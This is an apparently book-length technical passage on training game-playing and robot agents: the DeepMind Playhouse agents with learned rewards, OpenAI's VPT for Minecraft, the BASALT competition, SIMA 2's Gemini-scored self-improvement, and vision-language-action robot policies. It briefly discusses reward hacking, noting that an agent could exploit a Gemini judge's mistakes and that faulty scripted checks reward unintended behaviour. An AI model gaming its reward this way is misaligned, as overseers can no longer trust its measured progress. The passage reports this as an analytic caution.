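Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people can supply by playing live. The team's main solution was setter-replay. A program restores the house to the start of a recorded episode and replays the human setter's movements and messages step by step, while the agent acts freely as the solver. The reward model scores the agent's actions.

A replayed setter cannot react, so if the agent asks which ball to fetch, it gets no answer unless the recording happens to contain one, even though raters gave positive marks to relevant questions. The agent can therefore earn reward for asking but cannot properly learn to use the reply. It also practises only requests that someone has already made. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, which introduced this replay method, adds that the method would be impractical on a real robot. Replay depends on restoring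 a house exactly, which is difficult outside a simulator.

As an alternative, the team trained a second agent to imitate human setters, so that solvers could practice on new requests. Solvers trained with this artificial setter did as well in live sessions as those trained with setter-replay. They did worse on a test with deliberately difficult requests and equally well on an easier one.

The Interactive Agents Team started reinforcement learning from the cloned agent while continuing to train it on human demonstrations, as Shi and colleagues later did with their robot arm. The team also added a KL penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, but found that only the part of the policy that decides when to speak needed it.

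### Testing against people

The predicted reward rose steadily during training, by similar amounts on training episodes and on episodes the agent had never practised. This shows that the agent learned to raise the reward in general, without memorising particular episodes. The team used several separate tests to find out whether people liked the result.

The least resource-intensive tests were six scripted probes, in which a program gives a request from a template and checks the result. The probes covered going somewhere, lifting an object, putting one object next to another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. The team used them only for testing this agent. On the positioning task, imitation stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate.

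Live play is at the other extreme. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) describes sessions in the same five-minute format, with about 2,200 episodes per agent, or over 180 hours of human time. It also reports that people tend to give easier requests to less competent agents, so live scores can understate the difference between a weak agent and a strong one.

The Standardised Test Suite is a compromise between the two. A program replays a recorded episode up to a chosen point, usually just after a request, and makes the agent repeat the recorded solver's actions. The agent then takes over, and people watch a video of what it does and mark success or failure. Every agent faces the same situations, and judging takes less than a sixth of the human time that live play does.

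The paper compared how different tests ranked a set of imitation-trained agents. A rank correlation of 1 means that a test puts the agents in the same order as live play does.

| Test | Source of the requests | Judge | Rank correlation with live play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of recorded human actions | Recordings | Program | 0.46 |
| Scripted probes | Templates | Program | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | Recordings | People watching videos | 0.81 |

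The suite cannot test conversation or handing over an object, because the setter stands still after the agent takes over. A single overall score can also mislead. A version of the agent that received no images still answered questions reasonably well, presumably because many have few possible answers, but it almost always failed to follow instructions.

To test the agent trained with feedback, the team built a new set of 162 scenarios from episodes in which setters had tried to make the agent fail. Each agent played every scenario ten times, and people judged the resulting 1,620 videos per agent. The agent trained with reinforcement learning performed significantly better than one trained by imitation alone, and it finished tasks faster. With 71 million parameters, it also outperformed an imitation-only agent with 165 million.

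In live sessions, people rated 89% of the agent's interactions successful, significantly more than with imitation alone. The paper gives this as both 92% and 93% of the success rate for human solvers, which puts the human rate at about 96%.

The team repeated the comparison at four sizes, from 5 million to 165 million parameters. Adding reinforcement learning helped at every size, and larger agents did better. Because the reward model grew along with the agent, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain from size came from a better reward model and how much from a more capable policy.

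The agents improved less at answering questions than at following instructions. This may be partly because training weighted imitation far more heavily relative to reinforcement learning for speech (5 to 0.1) than for movement (1 to 0.5). The team does not offer this explanation, but suggests borrowing ideas from research on training chatbots with feedback.

### Scripted and learned rewards

The team also trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the six scripted probes, with the checking program providing the reward. The agent did well on the probes, but people gave it poor scores on the Standardised Test Suite. Probe scores had seemed a rough but usable guide to human opinion when ranking imitation-trained agents, but they were not a reliable guide for an agent trained directly on the probes.

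The rules cause part of the problem. To check whether an agent has lifted something, a programmer has to decide how high the object must go, and the right height for a cup makes little sense for a table. A colour check that accepts "blue" may reject "cyan" for the same object. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, correcting the scoring rule for counting changed the measured result by up to 30%. An agent trained on a faulty rule also learns the behaviour that the rule rewards by mistake.

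The other part is that the agent with scripted rewards practised on a narrow range of requests. It heard only template requests for six tasks, while the agent with the learned reward practised on thousands of requests that people had made up. The team thinks the first agent could not cope with the variety of real requests. The experiment changed both the source of the reward and the range of tasks, so it cannot show how much each mattered. The two are hard to separate in practice because nobody could write a checking program for every request a person might make.

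### Two rounds of tower building

The team also tested whether fresh feedback on the improved agent would improve it further, in two rounds on a single task, building towers.

Setters first asked the cloned agent to build various towers in 55,000 episodes. Raters marked the episodes, and the team trained a reward model and a new agent on the marked episodes. That agent then played another 66,000 episodes, which raters also marked. The team combined the new marks with the old ones, retrained the reward model and trained a second agent, again starting from the cloned one.

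DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the success rates on a separate tower-building test:

| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 28% |
| After one round of feedback | 57% |
| After two rounds of feedback | 72% |
| Human players | 61% |

The second round helped, but it also more than doubled the amount of feedback. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from judging the newer agent's behaviour and how much from having more data, because there was no comparison in which the cloned agent played all 121,000 episodes.

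In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, average players scored about 73% on an earlier version of the test suite, while experts scored close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 25 the player had not tried, and in 41 the problem was with the rating, for example because the rater was too strict or the answer was ambiguous. If the tower test has similar problems, an agent that beats the average player may still do much worse than a careful person can.

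### The risk of short-sighted agents

The Interactive Agents Team worries that its method may produce short-sighted agents. Raters find it easiest to judge what is happening at the moment, and every mark counts equally. If they don't recognise that an intermediate step is useful and often mark it as a mistake, the reward model may learn to penalise it. The agent may then avoid that step even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

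Suppose a setter asks for a lamp to go into a box that is already full of toys. The solver first has to take out some toys, but the instructions to raters listed picking up the wrong object as a negative event. A thoughtful rater would understand why the solver is removing the toys and mark the step as progress, but a reward model trained on thousands of negative marks for picking up the wrong object may not. The discount factor adds to the difficulty because it shrinks the reward for storing the lamp, which comes much later than the penalty for removing the toys.

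People could instead judge long stretches of behaviour as a whole to address this, but a single verdict on several minutes of activity gives the agent much less to learn from than 14 marks. It also makes it hard again to tell which of the many actions deserved the credit.

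## Game-playing agents trained from video, human judgement and model feedback

The Playhouse agent first learned by imitating play that people had recorded for its training. The web holds far more footage of people playing video games, but behavioural cloning needs the player's action at each moment, and a video shows only the result. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to fill in the missing actions for Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things from them, in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). Other researchers then used OpenAI's model in a competition with tasks that only people could score, and Google DeepMind later trained a game-playing agent on scores from another model.

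### Recovering key presses from video

Contractors played Minecraft while a program recorded the screen, every key press and every mouse movement. OpenAI used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes 128 consecutive frames of video (6.4 seconds) and infers the player's action at each frame. It can use the frames after an action as well as those before it. For example, if the inventory opens in the next frame, the player probably pressed E. A policy has to predict that key press from earlier frames alone, which requires inferring what the player intends.

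That makes labelling a video much easier than playing the game. On recordings kept out of training, the model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Baker and colleagues found the model about a hundred times more data-efficient than a cloned policy trained on the same recordings.

The researchers then searched the web and found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos. A classifier trained on 8,800 hand-labelled images removed footage with players' faces, channel logos or the wrong game mode. That left about 70,000 hours, or eight years of continuous play. The inverse dynamics model labelled all of it, and behavioural cloning on those labels produced a policy with half a billion parameters.

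OpenAI paid its contractors $20 an hour, so 70,000 hours of recordings would have cost about $1.4 million. It could have trained the labelling model on far fewer recordings than it did. In a smaller experiment, policies cloned from the model's labels stopped improving once the model had been trained on about 100 hours of recordings, which cost about $2,000.

### Playing with a keyboard and mouse

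The policy receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels and acts 20 times a second. It can press 20 keys and buttons and move the mouse by one of 11 amounts along each axis. These amounts are spaced more finely for small movements than for large ones, because dragging an item across a menu takes more precision than turning around.

A network that predicts each key separately can produce combinations that players don't use. Suppose half of players walk forward while attacking, and the other half step left while dropping an item. A network that treats the four keys as independent gives each a 50% chance. It then produces one of the two real combinations only one time in eight, and presses nothing one time in sixteen. Baker and colleagues therefore had the network choose among whole combinations of keys. Counting every key and mouse movement gives about 127 million combinations, which they reduced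 to fewer than 9,000 by ruling out pointless pairs such as forward and back, and by using a separate output for where the mouse goes.

As in the Playhouse, training on idle frames caused problems. People pressed nothing in 35% of frames, but early cloned policies often did nothing 95% of the time. Removing idle frames from the training data helped.

### From imitation to a diamond pickaxe

The pretrained policy could chop down trees, swim and hunt animals, but it had no particular goal. In an hour of play it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, which players need for most other items, while contractors made 5.44.

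OpenAI used supervised learning to fine-tune the policy on two narrower datasets. One was about 3,000 hours of the web videos whose descriptions suggested that the player was starting a new game, and fine-tuning on it improved the policy's existing skills. The other was about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house, and the policy fine-tuned on it also began to make wooden and stone tools.

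For reinforcement learning, the agent's goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game, which usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes. A program gave the reward by checking which items the agent had obtained, with no human feedback. A crafting table earned 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. Planks earned a twentieth of a point each, up to 20 planks, so that the agent would not keep collecting them instead of making a crafting table. Training took about 1.4 million episodes, or 27 years of play.

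| Policy at the start of reinforcement learning | KL penalty | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Occasional sticks, no reliable supply of logs |
| Pretrained on web videos | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on early-game videos | Yes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on early-game videos | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

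Random exploration fails because cutting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. If the agent attacks half the time, the chance of 60 in a row is about one in 10¹⁸.

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. People given the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes and found diamonds in 15%, but they made a diamond pickaxe in 12%, almost five times as often as the agent.

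In preliminary reinforcement learning runs, the policy that had learned to make stone tools from the house-building recordings learned faster at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after about 800,000 episodes. A policy's skill after supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will gain from reinforcement learning.

### Why the agent forgets

The web videos included players smelting iron in furnaces, so the pretrained policy may have had some ability to do it. But an agent can't smelt iron until it has made a pickaxe, mined ore and built a furnace. Until then, it earns no reward for smelting that would preserve the skill. Meanwhile, every update that improves log-cutting changes parameters that smelting also depends on. The agent can therefore lose the skill before it has a chance to use it, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

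Baker and colleagues therefore added this penalty to the training loss:

ρ × KL(pretrained policy ‖ current policy)

In the runs that began with supervised fine-tuning, the "pretrained policy" was the fine-tuned one. InstructGPT's penalty had the two policies in the opposite order. Suppose the pretrained policy uses a furnace 1% of the time in some situation, and the current policy's probability of doing so has fallen to 0.0001%. If there is only one other action, OpenAI's version gives a divergence of 0.08 and InstructGPT's gives 0.01. As the current policy's probability approaches zero, OpenAI's version grows without limit, while InstructGPT's never rises much above 0.01. OpenAI's order therefore strongly protects actions that the pretrained policy takes only occasionally.

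The penalty here preserved skills the agent was not using, whereas InstructGPT's guarded against an unreliable reward model. It also guided exploration by pushing the agent to act like human players, rather than at random, when it had no reason to prefer one action over another. The penalty's weight, ρ, started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, to roughly 0.03. This let the agent move further from human behaviour once it had learned what earned reward. Baker and colleagues found that too high a weight stopped the agent from improving, while too low a weight failed to protect its skills.

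Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes. The agent learned to obtain only the four items that the early-game policy could already get before reinforcement learning. The researchers tried five learning rates for this version and used the best, so a poor learning rate is unlikely to be the cause. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap is very large. Forgetting may not explain the whole gap, because the penalty also prevents destructive early updates and improves exploration, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

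### Tasks that only people can score

The MineRL BASALT competition uses Minecraft tasks that a program can't score, such as making a beautiful waterfall. According to *BEDD* (2023), which describes a dataset of BASALT demonstrations and evaluations, an agent needs human feedback or data even to identify what the task is, which is not true of most benchmarks.

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report on the 2022 competition, which drew 63 teams. The organisers supplied OpenAI's pretrained models and over 600 hours of demonstrations of four tasks:

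- find a cave (three minutes)
- build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it (five minutes)
- build a pen next to a village house, holding at least two animals of the same kind (five minutes)
- build a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place (12 minutes).

The instructions for the pen and house tasks also told players not to harm the village, for example by damaging houses or taking animals from existing pens. The agent had to press Escape when it finished, so it also had to recognise when the task was complete.

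The organisers ran the agents in the same set of worlds. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched videos of two agents and chose the one that had done better, or declared a draw. The workers had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and explain each choice in writing. The organisers discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049 from 65 workers. Draws made up 28% to 44% of the answers, depending on the task.

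A rating system called TrueSkill turned these comparisons into scores. It resembles the Bradley-Terry model but also tracks the uncertainty of each score. The organisers rescaled the ratings so that each task's average was zero. They used these comparisons for the final evaluation, not for training, although teams could collect other human feedback to train their agents.

| Entry | Main method | Average score |
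|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | Scripts, object detectors and a fine-tuned policy | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying actions from similar moments in demonstrations | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Modified behavioural cloning | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and human preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and human preferences | −0.38 |
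| Random actions | – | −1.35 |

GoUp won by dividing each task into parts. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's policy moved the agent, networks trained on hand-labelled images detected animals or flat ground, and scripts written by the team put up the walls and doors. Its lead came mainly from the waterfall and house tasks, where it scored 1.21 and 1.11.

UniTeam used OpenAI's network to find the moment in the demonstrations that most resembled the agent's current situation. The agent copied the demonstrator's next actions until the two situations differed too much or 128 steps had passed, and then searched again. The third-placed team, voggite, gave more weight to rare actions, such as emptying the water bucket, and wrote rules that changed the agent's behaviour afterwards. Under one rule, the agent was to climb down and take a picture of the water once it was flowing.

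All three winning entries relied on demonstrations and hand-built structure, not on a reward learned from preferences. KAIROS and KABasalt, which both won research prizes for their approach, came closest to the method of Christiano and colleagues. KAIROS trained a reward model on comparisons between videos of its own agent, and combined that reward with imitation and a KL penalty between successive policies. It beat the cloning baseline on the cave and house tasks but lost to it on the other two.

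This is weak evidence against learning from preferences. The organisers retrained each finalist's agents for at most four days on one graphics processor, with no more than ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. If a person watches two five-minute attempts in full before answering, ten hours allows only 60 comparisons. OpenAI's reinforcement learning for the diamond pickaxe used 80 processors for six days, with a reward that took almost no effort to compute. KABasalt also had to spend much of its effort on making OpenAI's model work with existing reinforcement-learning software. The competition still shows that, with little computing power and human feedback, a team could gain more by writing down what it knew about a task than by asking people to compare attempts.

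Limited memory was another obstacle. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) points out that OpenAI's policy takes in only 6.4 seconds of past frames. That is very little for building a house over 12 minutes. GoUp's scripts got around this by tracking which stage the building had reached.

### SIMA 2 and its training in many games

Scripts like GoUp's have to be rewritten for every task, and OpenAI's policy couldn't follow instructions, except in early experiments with video captions. DeepMind's first SIMA agent, from 2024, could follow short instructions such as "go to the campfire" in many different games, but it could handle only the vocabulary in its training data and couldn't reply. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes a successor built on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller Gemini models.

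SIMA 2 sees the game screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. It writes its actions as text in a fixed format, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write replies to the user and reasoning for its own use. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there.

Most of the data for supervised fine-tuning came from people playing games. In some recordings, a setter gave instructions to a solver, as in the Playhouse. In others, players described their actions afterwards. Neither kind included the player's reasoning, so Gemini Pro, a larger model, wrote reasoning and dialogue to fit a small set of good recordings.

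The SIMA Team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check automatically. Commercial games don't usually expose their internal state, so these programs often read messages on the screen. The scripted rewards in the Playhouse had covered only six kinds of task, whereas for SIMA 2, people explored many game situations and suggested tasks that a player could complete from each one.

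In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA agent and came close to experienced human players. The original Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, so general knowledge alone was not enough to play well. The team doesn't report separate gameplay results from before and after reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much that stage contributed.

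To keep the model from forgetting its general abilities, the SIMA Team mixed Gemini's original training data into supervised fine-tuning. After both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, SIMA 2 still scored lower than the original model, by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on mathematics and 19.5% on science questions, relative to the original scores. The team calls the loss minor, but that seems to understate the drop in science. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the mathematics loss, which was 25.5% after supervised fine-tuning alone, but increased the losses in coding and science.

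### Games the agent had never played

The SIMA Team measured success in two games that it had kept out of training: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA agent by more than ten percentage points in each. In Minecraft it completed 26 of 50 types of task, compared with two for its predecessor. Each type had 15 starting conditions, so this doesn't mean that it succeeded in half of all attempts. Gemini's general training had also taught it a good deal about Minecraft, so ASKA, which came out in 2024, is a better test of how the agent plays an unfamiliar game.

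On their first attempts, people who were new to both games completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons with the agent, because people tended to run out of time while agents tended to explore badly.

The researchers also tried SIMA 2 in The Gunk, a story-based game, where it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes while a person gave it instructions. In realistic scenes generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that creates interactive worlds, SIMA 2 could find its way to places the user named. Neither trial produced a success rate.

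### Practice with tasks and scores from Gemini

To improve SIMA 2 in a new game, the SIMA Team replaced both the person who sets tasks and the person who judges them with Gemini models:

1. One Gemini model looks at the current situation and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counts as success.
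4. SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as learning in new games without additional human-generated data, but the SIMA Team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

The team first tested the training on a fixed list of ASKA tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, its score was above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

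But these scores came from the same Gemini reward model that guided the training. Model judges make mistakes, and an agent that learned to exploit those mistakes would show the same rise in scores. The comparison with people may also understate human performance, because the scoring penalises unnecessary actions and a person may wander about while still doing the task well. Human ratings before and after training would have been much stronger evidence.

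Another ASKA test depended less on the judge. After the full training cycle, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, a person told the agent what to do next in a new game. The agent built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 had before this training. This is good evidence of new skill, but it covers only one path through one game.

The cycle also worked in Genie 3's generated worlds. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more, and it also improved on most of the test tasks in natural scenes. The tasks mainly involved finding and reaching something. Longer tasks would be difficult to practise there, since TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports that the worlds stay consistent for only about a minute.

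The SIMA Team leaves out much of what another laboratory would need to repeat the work. It does not report the model's size, the hours of gameplay used or the amount of computing. It also doesn't give the loss function for the self-improvement cycle, so readers can't tell whether the agent only imitated its best attempts or also learned from its bad ones. Most success rates appear only in bar charts. DeepMind released SIMA 2 as a preview to a small group of academics and game developers, which makes independent testing difficult.

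In DeepMind's Minecraft result of October 2026, four agents finished the game in about 27 hours by writing 2,783 programs to control their characters, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* reports that the agents did not use a keyboard or depend on the screen, and that they received structured information about the world that human players don't get. They played once, on the easy setting. Because the agents relied on programs and structured information, the run tested planning and programming more than the skill that SIMA 2 learned. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode", and a robot that relies on its cameras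 has to work in much the same way.

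## Turning a vision-language model into a robot policy by supervised fine-tuning

SIMA 2 can write its actions as text because a keyboard has a limited number of keys. A robot arm moves by distances and angles that can take any value, and its motors need new values many times a second. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. Its training data may show that people lift a mug by the handle, but hardly any of it records how far a wrist should move in the next fiftieth of a second.

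Developers close this gap mainly by behavioural cloning on robot demonstrations, which turns the model into a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The pretrained model inside a VLA is called its backbone. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) and the open model OpenVLA (2024) produce movements as tokens. The π0 family, which the company Physical Intelligence began in 2024, generates continuous movements instead.

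### Movements as tokens

RT-2 and OpenVLA divide the range of each part of a command into 256 bins and give each bin a token from the model's vocabulary. A typical command has seven parts: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The model writes seven tokens, and a program converts them into a movement. Training uses the same next-token loss as for text.

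If one part covers a range of 10 cm, each bin is about 0.39 mm wide, so rounding shifts the hand by at most 0.2 mm. Few household tasks need more precision than that.

Google DeepMind reported that RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in situations its robot data did not cover, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. This suggested that knowledge from web images and text could carry over to a robot. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, then beat a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 by 16.5 percentage points over 29 tasks. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 demonstrations, which *RoboHarness* (Qu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) converts to about 1,650 hours.

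Speed is a bigger problem than precision. An arm that takes 50 seven-part commands a second needs 350 tokens a second. The model has to produce them one at a time, which leaves about 2.9 milliseconds for each. A high command rate also weakens the training signal. An arm barely changes speed in a fiftieth of a second, so the correct token is often the same as the one seven tokens earlier. The model can reach a low loss by copying that earlier token, without learning much about the task.

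FAST, a method from 2025, addresses both problems by compressing a whole chunk of actions before turning it into tokens. It describes each part of the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, much as JPEG does with images. Suppose a hand moves 2, 4, 4 and 2 mm in four steps. The transform turns these numbers into 6, 0, −2 and 0, so only two numbers are needed to describe the movement. The compression is far greater for smooth movements with 50 steps. FAST then rounds the results, which sets most of the fast waves to zero, and assigns a single token to each common sequence of numbers.

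### Why the average movement can fail

A network could avoid tokens by predicting each movement as a number and minimising the squared distance to the demonstrated one. This fails when a task can be done well in several ways.

Suppose a robot has to get past an obstacle straight ahead. Half of the demonstrations pass 10 cm to the left of its centre and half pass 10 cm to the right. If the policy predicts a sideways movement of a cm, its expected loss is

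½(a + 10)² + ½(a − 10)² = a² + 100

The loss is lowest at a = 0, which sends the robot into the obstacle. Passing correctly on either side gives a loss of 200, twice as high.

Action tokens avoid the problem because the model can give the left and right bins a probability of 50% each and then pick one. But a policy that picks again at every step may switch back and forth between left and right. If it makes four independent choices while the robot is still in front of the obstacle, all four agree only one time in eight. With a chunk of actions predicted together, the policy chooses a side once for the whole movement.

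Longer chunks make a robot slower to react. If it carries out all of a 50-step chunk at 50 steps a second, it acts for a second without responding to new camera images. Developers therefore often have the robot carry out only the first part of a chunk before predicting again. In one test, Qu and colleagues had π0.5 predict a new chunk after every five actions.

### Flow matching

The π0 models generate continuous action chunks with an action head, a smaller network that takes the backbone's internal signals as input. *Qwen-VLA* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses the same design, with a backbone of about 4 billion parameters and an action head of 1.15 billion.

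The action head learns by flow matching. Training takes a demonstrated chunk a and a chunk of random noise z, picks a number s between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

x_s = (1 − s)z + sa

The network v sees the mixture, the value of s and the observation o. It learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstrated action:

loss = average of ‖v(x_s, s, o) − (a − z)‖²

To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in several small steps.

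This loss is also a squared distance, so the network still predicts an average. But it averages only over the demonstrations that fit the point it has reached, and these change as s grows. In the obstacle example, with a perfectly trained network, noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm and five steps, a point that starts 5 cm to the right moves to 4.0, 3.3, 3.4, 6.0 and finally 10.0 cm, where the demonstrations passed the obstacle. A point that starts 5 cm to the left ends at 10 cm on the left. A single large step would take both points to zero and into the obstacle, because at the start each point fits the demonstrations on both sides equally well.

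Each step adjusts the whole chunk at once, so a longer chunk or a robot with more joints doesn't need more steps. However, the method doesn't directly give a probability for each action, which complicates reinforcement learning.

### Preserving what the backbone knows

Fine-tuning on robot data can cause catastrophic forgetting, just as SIMA 2 lost some of its general ability after training on games. The backbone may become worse at recognising a brand of soup or understanding a complicated sentence. A new action head adds to the risk because it starts with random parameters. The Qwen Team warns that the head's noisy early gradients may disrupt the backbone before the head has learned anything useful.

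One remedy, which the developers of RT-2 and SIMA 2 also used, is co-training on general image and text data. For Qwen-VLA, the total loss is

λ_act × flow-matching loss + λ_vl × next-token loss

where the two weights balance the tasks. About 8.5% of the training mixture consists of image and language data, such as questions about the positions of objects.

The Qwen Team also starts by training the action head alone, with the backbone frozen and no images. The head takes an instruction such as "pick up the red cup" and a description of the robot, and learns what kind of movement usually follows. The team then adds images and trains both parts together.

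Physical Intelligence's method, knowledge insulation, stops the action head's gradients from reaching the backbone. The backbone instead learns about robots by predicting compressed action tokens, and it also trains on answering questions about web images. Meanwhile, the action head learns to turn the backbone's signals into smooth movements. After training, the robot uses only the action head to move. Qwen-VLA lets the gradients through after its initial stage, so the two teams disagree on whether the backbone needs this protection throughout training.

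### One model for many bodies

Some robots take commands as changes in hand position, while others take them as target angles for every joint. Earlier developers often built a separate output layer for each robot, but the Qwen Team uses a single action head for all of them.

Every training example for Qwen-VLA begins with a sentence or two that name the robot and give its number of arms, any movable waist or wheeled base, the number of commands per second and the number of actions to predict. The instruction comes last. Switching to another robot from the training data therefore means changing the text but not the network.

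The output is a table of fixed size. A robot that needs only seven numbers per step uses the first seven columns, and a mask excludes the rest from the loss. The loss averages over the columns in use, so a two-armed robot with many joints does not get more weight than a simple arm.

The numbers are on a common scale, but the same number can mean a different movement in each dataset. For each part of a command, the team maps the dataset's 1st percentile to −1 and its 99th to +1, and clips anything beyond. Suppose these percentiles are −2 and 2 cm per step for one robot's sideways movements, and −10 and 10 cm for another's. An output of 0.5 then moves the first robot 1 cm and the second 5 cm. The model can only tell which movement is appropriate from the description and the images, so a wrong description could produce a badly wrong movement.

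Qwen-VLA treats human hands as another type of robot body. It represents each wrist's movement with six numbers and compresses the 45 numbers that describe a hand's joints into ten, which capture the most common hand shapes. This lets the team train the model on recordings of people who aren't operating a robot.

### Collecting demonstrations

Teleoperating the robot with a controller or a second arm gives the most direct data. The robot can make every recorded movement, and the operator has to work with the robot's own cameras and grip. But each recording occupies both a robot and an operator.

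Sensor gloves make it possible to collect demonstrations without a robot. They record the wearer's finger and wrist movements as they handle real objects, and some also measure touch. Software then has to translate these movements to a robot hand, which has different fingers and may be unable to repeat them.

First-person video is even easier to collect, because people can wear a camera while they work. Software supplies the missing actions by estimating their hand positions in each frame, much as OpenAI's labelling model did for the actions in Minecraft videos. The estimates contain errors, and a video doesn't show how hard someone squeezed an object.

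The table gives the sizes of some datasets that 2026 models use, according to Qu and colleagues and the Qwen Team.

| Dataset | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World | Robot demonstrations | 2,976 hours |
| DROID | Robot demonstrations | 350 hours |
| RoboMIND | Robot demonstrations | 306 hours |
| EgoVerse | First-person recordings of people | Over 1,300 hours |
| EgoDex | First-person recordings with hand tracking | 829 hours |
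| Text-and-motion data for Qwen-VLA | Paths planned by software, without images | Over 14,000 hours |

Most robot recordings are short. AgiBot World contains about a million, averaging 11 seconds each. Developers combine many such datasets. For example, Qwen-VLA's training data includes over 10,000 hours from public sources and over 1,000 hours that its team collected. Physical Intelligence recorded about 400 hours on mobile robots for π0.5, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other robots or the web.

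Recording 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations would cost $200,000 in wages at the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its Minecraft players. The wages would double if operators spent half their time resetting scenes and repeating failed attempts. Robots and repairs would cost extra.

More hours of robot demonstrations don't guarantee a better policy. Qu and colleagues tested nine robot models on picking up 100 different objects in simulation. Faster-WAM, which learned from less than four hours of demonstrations, picked up 61, more than several models trained on thousands of hours. It is a world action model built on a video-generation model, and it predicts how the scene will change as well as what to do. The result suggests that what a model learns before training on robot data can matter more than the number of robot hours. It doesn't show that robot data is unimportant, because some of the hours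 are estimates and the models differ in many other ways.

### Where VLAs stand in 2026

VLAs now rarely fail on familiar tests. The Qwen Team reports that Qwen-VLA has a 97.9% success rate on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured 97.2% for π0.5 in *Toward Agentic Robotics*.

These scores drop sharply when the scene changes. LIBERO-PRO alters the objects, positions, wording or goals of the same tasks. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) reports the following success rates on LIBERO-PRO when objects are in new positions. OpenVLA-OFT is a later, faster version of OpenVLA.

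| Group of tasks | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14% | 53% | 60% |
| Object | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Goal | 0% | 29% | 41% |
| Long tasks | 0% | 6% | 11% |

π0.5 coped well with reworded instructions, succeeding in 91% to 97% of trials. When the task itself changed, it succeeded in only 10% to 55%. This pattern suggests that the model partly repeats movements that worked in the training scenes, even when the instruction or the position of an object calls for something else.

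Kondoh and colleagues blame behavioural cloning, which shows a model what an expert did but never what would have been wrong. Their method, CounterAlign, pairs an expert's movement with a different instruction, as in the Playhouse team's synthetic negatives, and trains a reward model to score the mismatch as bad. It then uses the learned reward to weight each demonstrated movement in the flow-matching loss. CounterAlign improved results in every row of the table without new robot data, but still failed in almost nine out of ten long tasks.

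Success rates are much lower on harder tests. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, including tower building and pouring. On its leaderboard of 10 September 2026, the best of 40 policies, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.3%, and π0.5 had 6.9%. Physical Intelligence has followed π0.5 with π*0.6 and π0.7, but neither is among the leading entries that *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists from that leaderboard.

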